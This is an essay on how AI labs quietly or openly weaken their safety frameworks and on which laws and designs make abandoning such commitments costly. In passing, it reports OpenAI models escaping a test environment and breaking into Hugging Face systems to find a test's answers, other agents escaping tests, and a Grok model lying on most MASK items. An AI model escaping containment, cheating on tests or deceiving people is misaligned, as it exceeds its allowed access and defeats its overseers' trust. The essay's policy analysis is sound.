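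The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. It sent evidence about nine companies to seven outside experts, who graded each company in six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were already known for serious concerns about advanced AI. Another panellist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own framework.

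These leanings matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts. The finding isn't wholly independent of Stelling's work, since her organisation, SaferAI, supplied some of the evidence on frameworks. The panel received its evidence in June 2026, so it could not consider Anthropic's decision to delay training that November.

Meta announced its change plainly. Its old framework barred it from releasing a model in the "high" risk category, and its 2026 changelog recorded the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic also explained at length why it had given up its promise to pause. The labs were apparently more willing to admit dropping a famous promise than changing the smaller ones alongside it. A lab gains little by hiding a change to a famous promise, because people will notice it anyway.

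### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI was open about its most controversial change too. In April 2025 it added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and included it in the list of changes. The clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

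OpenAI set itself four conditions for making an adjustment. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge that it is making one. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The last condition allows competing labs to weaken their safeguards step by step. Suppose Halden has a similar clause and tests its models for thirty days, while a rival tests for ten. Halden could cut its testing to eleven days and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival then cut its testing to five days, Halden could cut to six. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but Halden would decide for itself whether it had met it.

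However, Stelling and colleagues cite an argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause also sets conditions, which makes it more demanding than the general right to revise the framework that OpenAI already has.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. If it did, it would have to announce the adjustment and defend a claim about a competitor's safeguards. A lab could much more easily argue that its own rule had never applied, as OpenAI did in February 2026.

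### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, because OpenAI could not rule out that it could automate serious attacks. For such a model, the Preparedness Framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when OpenAI's own staff used it, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging research.

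OpenAI had not put the full safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company explained that it had "recently realized" its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when high cybersecurity capability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, and promised to clarify the rule in future versions of the framework.

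The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore violating a new California law that requires large developers to follow their frameworks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI added that the model had gone through its full testing process and that its internal Safety Advisory Group had helped judge the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, did not think the wording was ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

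OpenAI's reading is possible and has some logic, since a model that is good at hacking but can't pursue a long plan is less likely to escape its developer's control. But the company admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect measures. Its reading therefore makes a safeguard depend on an ability it can't reliably detect, and OpenAI resolved that uncertainty in its own favour. It had been more cautious about hacking, where it activated the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule out the danger.

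The system card also reports that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work. This makes the lack of a proper test more worrying, though it doesn't prove that the model had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it.

OpenAI at least disclosed its interpretation when it released the model. The interpretation would have been more convincing if OpenAI had clarified the rule months earlier, before it knew which model would benefit. A company can't expect outsiders to accept its reading of a rule without question if it discovers the ambiguity just as the rule becomes burdensome.

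The dispute resumed in July, after two newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a test they were taking. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, so Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as its reason.

Several experts also thought the models might have reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the definition of "Critical" mentions unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that OpenAI did not answer Fortune's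 question about this. The company promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

### Google's updated model and xAI's honesty limit

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, describes two further disputes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She is one of the accusers, but she includes the companies' replies.

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project therefore asked whether Google had published any.

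A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used it for seven days before Google published an evaluation of it.

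That suspicion is plausible but unproven. Some of the higher score probably came from the extra thinking time, so the score doesn't show that Google had changed the underlying model. Google's two answers are also consistent, since a company can consider its old tests sufficient and run more anyway. But if Google did run extra tests, it could have settled most of the dispute by publishing a summary.

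xAI's case is simpler because its rule had a number in it. Its August 2025 framework set a limit for deployment based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. xAI would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because it had built the model for programming.

A programming model may well have fewer opportunities than a general chatbot to mislead the public. But Gallagher argues that dishonesty could be more dangerous in a programming model, because it can act on a user's computer and report on its own work. If xAI had wanted to exempt such models, it could have written the exemption a week earlier. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with general language about acceptable risk and, as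 usual, published no explanation.

### Pledges that nobody can compare

When a company stops honouring a promise to a government, the change is even harder to detect, because there is no revised text to compare with the original. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House pledges, they first had to decide what the pledges meant. Two of them separately judged 480 combinations of company and requirement and agreed on only 76%. Vague wording was a major cause of the disagreements.

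Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show from public documents that they shared private information about risks with the government. No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand what AI can and can't do. But only one of the eight pledges included a promise to publish information.

The scores also can't show whether a low-scoring company had weakened its practices since 2023 or never adopted them. A weak promise with no reporting therefore lets a company do little from the start and later do less without anyone noticing.

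### What silence shows about compulsion

A lab forced to weaken a commitment can usually shift some of the blame by saying so. Silence is therefore some evidence that the lab was not forced.

If a lab weakens a commitment without saying so, its silence is evidence against a later claim that it was forced to. That evidence is weaker when the pressure came from a government, because the lab may not want to anger the government, which may also have demanded secrecy as part of its threat. Rivals can't demand secrecy, so silence counts more heavily against a later claim that competition forced the change.

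A secret threat is also unlikely to explain most of the changes Zhu found. They concern matters such as how a lab tests its models, who oversees decisions and how often it reviews its policy. No government is known to have asked a lab to weaken any of these, whereas the Pentagon's well-documented demands were about what the military could do with the models.

Carelessness is a better explanation for many silent changes. It makes a lab less guilty of concealment, but it doesn't support a claim of compulsion, because nobody forced the lab to make the mistake. In the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex, Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1, none of the labs claimed to have been forced. Each argued that it had followed its rules or that the rule didn't apply.

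Outsiders applying the fit check can also compare a lab's stated reason with its silent changes. Competition might explain why Google DeepMind wanted to consider rivals' models when deciding whether to deploy its own, but it doesn't explain why the company stopped naming the councils that make that decision.

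## Can the law make abandoning a commitment costly?

A lab that weakens a safety commitment usually breaks no law, whether or not it admits the change, because most of these commitments were never legally binding. But California and the European Union now place legal duties on labs that publish safety frameworks, and New York will do so from January 2027. Older laws against misleading customers and investors also cover what labs say about safety. These laws make it riskier for a lab to break a commitment it still publishes, but they do much less to stop it from rewriting the commitment first.

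### Why a public pledge is seldom a contract

English and American courts generally enforce a promise only if someone gave or promised something in return. A lab that publishes a safety framework asks for nothing in return, so normally nobody can sue if the lab breaks it.

A promise to the public can occasionally become a contract. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill used it as directed and caught influenza, and the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. The company had specified what readers had to do to earn the money, and had announced that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show it was serious. Safety frameworks, by contrast, don't require readers to do anything, and labs reserve the right to change them.

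American courts sometimes enforce a promise made for nothing in return if someone reasonably relied on it and lost out as a result. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because Anthropic had promised to pause might try this argument. But she would have to show that it was reasonable to rely on a document that the company could revise at any time. Members of the public, who have the most to lose from an unsafe model, would find the argument even harder to make, since few of them made a decision based on the promise.

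A customer can write a safeguard into its contract with a lab and sue if the lab drops it. But the customer can also agree to drop the safeguard without anyone else's consent.

### Misleading customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their choices. If a lab advertised that it tested every model for dangerous abilities but didn't, the FTC could bring a case. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order that lasts many years and seek fines if the company breaks it.

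This law is aimed at false statements, and a lab that openly announces it will no longer pause has told consumers the truth. The FTC has gone further with privacy policies. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal data, rented it out anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to data it already held. Gateway's customers had handed over their data under the old terms, whereas a lab's customers have seldom given up anything comparable in return for a safety commitment. A business that paid for a year's access because of a particular safeguard might come close.

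Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines, and investors can sue for their losses, which at a large lab could reach billions of dollars. Anthropic has been more exposed to such claims since it began selling shares to the public in November 2026.

But a company can satisfy securities law by warning its investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's registration document warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down its willingness to pay for safety, and took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. A month later, Anthropic delayed training unilaterally. Investors who have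 read such a document can hardly claim they were deceived if Anthropic drops a safeguard, though they might have a stronger claim if it kept an expensive promise it had never disclosed to them.

Courts also tend to dismiss investors' claims based on vague language, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously. A lab that worries about lawsuits therefore has a reason to avoid precise promises.

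### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The framework must describe the lab's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside testing and the security of model weights. The lab sets the thresholds and safeguards itself.

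If the lab makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define a material modification or require a list of changes. A lab can therefore give a good reason for one change without mentioning the others.

The deadline also runs from the date of the change, so the public may learn of the change only after a model has been released. Suppose Halden, the imaginary lab, cuts its outside testing from thirty days to ten on 1 March, releases a model on 12 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. Critics could argue that the old, published version still bound Halden on 12 March, and the text of the law doesn't settle whether it did.

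SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a lab manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This could make some cover stories risky. If Halden blamed a threat that nobody had made, the state could argue that Halden had misled the public about how it manages risk. But if Halden blamed "the competitive environment", the state would struggle to prove that this was false, let alone said in bad faith.

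Only California's attorney general can sue for the fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a California Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

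xAI's framework is a good test of the duty to explain changes. In June 2026 xAI removed its numerical limit on how often a model may lie, and Zhu found no published account of that revision, which contained 44 material changes. If xAI really published no justification within thirty days, it appears to have broken the law. The attorney general is not known to have fined xAI, or OpenAI over its disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

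SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's old ban on military use and Google's promises about weapons and surveillance would mostly have fallen outside its scope.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a stricter law than California's. Its RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with duties close to California's. Developers must publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first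 violation and $3 million for later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS covering the period to June 2026, found a similar pattern in other states, where the most ambitious bills had failed and modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did had become law.

The EU's AI Act goes further than regulating paperwork, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, the act's term for large-scale harms from such models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused but still has to obey the act.

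Labs that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This is a kind of pause commitment, and Anthropic remained a signatory when it dropped its own pledge to pause. Signatories write their own criteria for what is acceptable, which loosens the promise, but the European Commission can question those criteria, which no American regulator can do under SB 53. Zhu reports that signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why they changed them, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

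The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

| Law | What the lab must do | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Can the lab weaken its own text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception law | Not mislead consumers | FTC | Usually none for a first offence | Yes, if it is open about it |
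| Securities law | Not mislead investors | Securities and Exchange Commission; investors | No fixed limit on investors' damages | Yes, if it warns them |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it, justify material changes | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, with a justification within thirty days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework and follow it | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Yes |
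| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Keep systemic risks acceptable; explain changes | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, but only if it still manages the risks adequately |

### Fines and revenue

Gallagher observed early in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company would earn in about 26 minutes at that rate. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $600 million, or eleven days' revenue. By October Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz.

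The gain from breaking a commitment can be much larger than a million dollars. Suppose Halden also earns $20 billion a year, and a new model would raise that by 5%, or $1 billion. If Halden cuts its promised tests short and releases the model 18 days early, it gains about $49 million. Even if California were certain to catch it and impose the full fine, Halden would be about $48 million ahead.

California could claim several violations, and courts haven't settled how to count them. A lab might also lose customers, staff and investors if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules. For a large lab, that publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than California's fine, though the EU's fine is big enough to deter a lab by itself.

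### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then had to decide which of its promises the law would cover. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) to meet its legal duties. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. Two months later, Anthropic dropped the RSP's pause commitment.

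Gallagher, of the Midas Project, considers this the most important failure among the labs she studied. In her account, the FCF defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore had no legal force, and its legally binding document left most decisions to the company's discretion. She argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with the FCF because the company had designed it to be easy to satisfy. If the most safety-conscious lab treats a law this way, she expects the others to follow.

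Anthropic explained that the RSP reflects what it believes best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. This distinction is reasonable, since a company may want to experiment with an ambitious policy without risking a lawsuit each time it misses a deadline by a few days, as Anthropic did in 2024. But it doesn't explain why the FCF couldn't include the safeguards Anthropic was already using and had no plans to remove.

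In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". As Anthropic understood the law, that protection did not cover the RSP, though SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that California might argue that it includes the RSP. Even if the RSP had been the legal document, SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to drop the pause commitment as long as it published its reasons, which it did at length. The law would have mattered more if Anthropic had left the commitment in the document and then broken it.

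The law permits revisions to the legally binding document, the FCF, and its changelog, which Zhu reproduces, records three by July 2026. Anthropic revised its risk levels in March, six days after the new RSP came out. In June it rewrote its thresholds for AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons, saying that the new wording better reflected the threats. In July it changed the AI research threshold again to match the latest RSP. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check its description of the changes.

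### Does legal force make labs promise less?

If a lab can be fined for breaking its own framework, each precise promise in the framework exposes it to a fine, and it can avoid that risk by leaving the promise out. Halden's lawyers would prefer "appropriate outside testing" to "thirty days of outside testing", because the second wording could put the company in court if the testers left on day 28.

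Two other labs made changes that fit this worry. xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with wording about risk acceptance criteria that closely resembles the EU code's. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it cut its framework reviews to the code's minimum. In both cases, the legal standard seems to have given the lab a respectable way to promise less.

However, the RSP lost its central promise while it was still voluntary, so labs can retreat even when they face no legal liability. Some labs had also promised very little before the law. Lawfare notes that SB 53 compels transparency from companies that had not followed good safety practice, such as xAI. The law may therefore make the least careful labs more careful, while making the most careful ones slightly less so.

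One remedy is for someone other than the labs to set minimum safeguards. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who worked in the White House in 2025, argues against having legislators do this. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed standards may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which standards are best. He would rather technologists took the lead. The labs' experience supports him. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for AI research several times in 2026, and a legislature that had fixed the February version in law might have needed years to correct it.

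Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't conclude that the labs should. American companies follow accounting standards written by an independent board that a federal regulator oversees. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed something similar for AI. The government would choose the goals and license private bodies to work out how to meet them. No such system exists yet, and it would need experts who understand frontier models and don't depend on the labs for their income.

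Ball's argument is about who should choose the safeguards, and it doesn't justify labs being less open about changing them. A law could let labs choose their own safeguards and still require them to publish any change before it takes effect. Zhu recommends requiring labs to list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The existing duty to justify changes has had no visible effect on silent revision. The labs' accounts omitted or only partly identified 60% of material changes before SB 53 took effect and 67% afterwards, although Zhu had only eight revisions to compare.

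### Three current tests

The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in mid-October 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC could compare the marketing with the safeguards to see whether either company misled its customers. On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but didn't name them. The agency is not known to have charged anyone.

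Anthropic told investors that the investigation could be expensive and might force it to change how it designs its models. It also expected to keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. That fear is understandable after its fight with the Pentagon, but the FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms. A consumer investigation would become coercive if an official offered to drop it in return for an unrelated concession, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

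On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking a judge to halt development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a broad California statute against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs suing under it generally have to show that they lost money or property, which could be difficult here. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a day after the filing no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

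The complaint quotes lab executives' warnings about catastrophe, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly", as evidence that the companies know their work is dangerous. Making the labs keep their old promises is not its main aim. If the suit succeeds, it could restrain the labs far more than any framework has. But the suit also gives them a reason to warn the public less, and Anthropic's new Risk Reports are useful only if the company admits unwelcome facts in them.

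The third test is in Brussels, where the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research, which would put such testing beyond the Commission's reach. Whether the Act covers research matters for any promise to pause, because a lab would have to stop training a model, or stop using it internally, long before there was a product to regulate.

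### The law as a reason to refuse

A legal duty can also help a lab that wants to keep its commitments. Suppose a large customer asks Halden to switch off the classifiers that screen for biological weapons. If the classifiers are only company policy, the customer can threaten to leave and hope that Halden gives in. But if Halden's published framework requires them, Halden can answer that switching them off would break California law. The same answer works on an impatient investor. Rivals in the same position have to refuse such requests too, which reduces the competitive pressure.

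This protection is only as strong as the framework, which Halden can rewrite. A determined customer can ask Halden to do that first. Halden would have to publish a justification, which would at least make the change public. A minimum safeguard set by law would protect Halden better, because Halden could not waive it.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. A lab may not punish them for telling the authorities or their managers that it has broken the law or created a substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Employees are among the few people who know whether a threat caused a lab to change its policy, so their reports could provide evidence that outsiders rarely see.

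The law offers much less help against the federal government. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If the Pentagon's contract required Halden to remove a safeguard, Halden couldn't rely on California law to refuse. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. So neither law would have helped Anthropic much in February 2026, when Hegseth demanded that it drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

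Congress could also remove the state protections. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks. Anthropic has argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacts rules at least as strong as the toughest measures in the company's own policy proposals. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which is already law. The act shields companies from liability for what they do to comply with orders under it, so a lab that received a valid order could lose its legal excuse for refusing and could cite the order as a legal reason for complying.

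## How can a lab design a promise that is costly to abandon?

Labs can legally rewrite most of their promises, and California's fines are small compared with what a large lab can earn by releasing a model early. But a lab can make its promises harder to abandon. If it means to keep a promise, doing so makes the promise more believable and gives the lab a reason to refuse customers and investors who want it dropped.

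### When abandoning a promise pays

A lab that only weighs costs against benefits will abandon a promise when

G > p × L + C

G is what the lab gains by abandoning the promise, and p is the chance that someone who can punish the lab will notice. L is what the lab loses if they do notice, and C is what it loses whether or not an outsider notices, for example because engineers resign.

Halden, the imaginary lab, has promised 30 days of outside testing. If it stops after 12, it can release its model early and gain about $50 million. It puts the chance of discovery at 20% and expects discovery to cost it $100 million in fines and lost customers and staff. Resignations will cost another $5 million whether or not anyone finds out. The expected cost of stopping early is 0.2 × 100 + 5, or $25 million, which is less than the gain, so Halden breaks its promise. The table shows how the result changes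 with other invented numbers.

| Case | Chance of notice | Loss if noticed | Expected cost, including the $5 million | What Halden does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | $100 million | $25 million | Breaks the promise |
| Discovery more likely | 50% | $100 million | $55 million | Keeps it |
| Larger loss | 20% | $250 million | $55 million | Keeps it |
| Larger loss, but a good excuse halves it | 20% | $125 million | $30 million | Breaks it |
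| Halden repeals the promise openly | 100% | $30 million | $35 million | Repeals it |

Halden keeps its promise if the chance of discovery rises above 45%, or if the loss rises above $225 million. A larger loss has little effect when discovery is very unlikely. If the chance were 2%, the loss would have to exceed $2.25 billion.

Cover reduces what a lab loses by breaking its promise. If Halden can blame a ministry, and the public then holds only half as much against the company, Halden again gains more than it loses by breaking the promise.

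Better detection can't deter a lab from openly repealing a promise, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment, because the repeal is already public. People tend to mind an honest repeal less than a secret breach, so the table gives it a smaller loss. To deter an open repeal, a lab has to raise the loss, reduce the gain or make the decision itself harder.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want to make their own promise hard to break. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to free his captive but fears that the captive will go to the police. The captive can promise not to, but once he is free he has no reason to keep his word. Schelling suggested that the captive could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. This makes the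 captive more vulnerable, but it also lets the kidnapper trust him enough to free him. Schelling also argued that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because few people would lend to a borrower they couldn't sue. A lab that can revise its framework whenever it likes has given nobody this kind of power to punish it for breaking a promise.

The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to threats between states. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), he argued that leaders who back down from a public threat face an "audience cost", because people at home punish them for it. Foreign governments know this, so they take the threat more seriously.

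In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared two ways leaders can make a promise or threat believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to face a penalty later if they break their word, or sink costs by taking on an expense now, such as mobilising troops, that they bear whatever they do afterwards. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

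The condition above leaves out a lab's sunk costs, because the money is gone whether or not the lab keeps its promise. Sunk costs can still show that the lab cares, and some reduce what it would gain by backing out later. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic had repaired over 18,000 flaws in its internal security and built tightly controlled computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Because Anthropic has already paid for this work, it would save less by relaxing its security next year.

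The most important audience for a lab's promises may be the people it wants to hire. Amodei wrote in November that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he said, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a lab that drops such a practice will find it harder to hire. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates might name a practice partly to seem a good fit, which would exaggerate its importance. Investors are another audience, and they may punish a lab for keeping an expensive promise.

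### Making a breach easier to notice

A redline, which is a copy of a document that marks the changes from the previous version, makes outsiders more likely to notice a weakened commitment. A computer can produce one by comparing the two files, so nobody at the lab has to remember what changed. Some labs have published redlines. They are less useful when a lab rewrites a whole document or moves a commitment to another document.

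A lab can publish an itemised list to explain which commitments became weaker and why, but the lab writes the list itself, and published lists have left out many changes or described them vaguely. If the lab also publishes a redline of the policy, readers can check the list against it.

Neither helps if a lab leaves the text alone and wrongly claims that its model has not reached a threshold. Catching that requires someone independent to judge the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came close to such an audit in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the subject of one of the company's thresholds. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the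 information could help other developers move faster.

METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended on it. Other auditors should insist on the same right, because it lets readers see where they are relying on the auditor's word. However, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The problem may get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

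Embedded evaluators can watch a lab continuously. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei reported in November that the first evaluators had begun work. Anthropic invited them voluntarily, though, so it could presumably ask them to leave. Dismissing them would be more awkward if they had a fixed term and made a public statement if it ended early.

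Employees may see a breach before any evaluator does. California already requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. A channel that leads only to the executives who decided to break the promise won't help much, so reports should also reach the board and the outside evaluators. Even then, many employees own shares in the lab, and a report that delays a model could cost them a lot of money.

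### Making a breach more expensive

A contract makes a promise more expensive to break because the other party can sue, but this only works if that party wants the lab to keep its promise. Anthropic wrote its limits on military use into its arrangements with the Pentagon, but the Pentagon itself wanted them removed. Halden would do better to promise its thirty days of testing to a hospital network or a public health charity, in a contract that bars both sides from waiving the promise privately. A charity might struggle to prove that a breach had lost it money, so the contract should set the damages in advance. Courts may still refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty rather than reasonable compensation.

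Halden could also deposit money that it would lose if it broke its promise. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company did something similar when it announced its £1,000 deposit in 1891, but no leading AI lab seems to have tried it. At the starting point in the table, Halden would have to risk more than $125 million on top of its existing losses. A smaller deposit might backfire, because executives could treat it as the price of a shorter test. Someone neutral, not the recipient of the money, would have to decide whether Halden had broken the promise.

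If a lab that relaxes a commitment states a condition for restoring it, outsiders can see when the lab fails to do so. The condition also reduces what the lab gains from relaxing the commitment, because it expects to operate under the weaker rule for less time. Anthropic's promise to delay if all its closest rivals have strong protections works in a similar way, but Anthropic judges the evidence itself. A date would be easier to check. For example, Halden could cut its tests from thirty days to twelve and promise to return to thirty on 1 June unless it publishes a reason not to.

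### Making the decision slower

A notice period requires a lab to publish a weaker rule some time before it takes effect. The delay can remove the gain from a hasty change. Halden can't save 18 days by shortening its tests if it must wait 60 days before using the shorter ones. Staff and customers also get time to object while the old rule still applies. California's law and the EU's code of practice, however, let labs report changes after making them.

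A notice period could also help a lab resist an ultimatum. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and a lab with a sixty-day rule could reply that it had no power to agree so quickly. That works only if the lab can't waive the rule on its own, for example because it has promised the notice period in a contract. Changes that strengthen safeguards should take effect immediately. An exception for emergencies, however, would tempt a lab to declare one to avoid the notice period.

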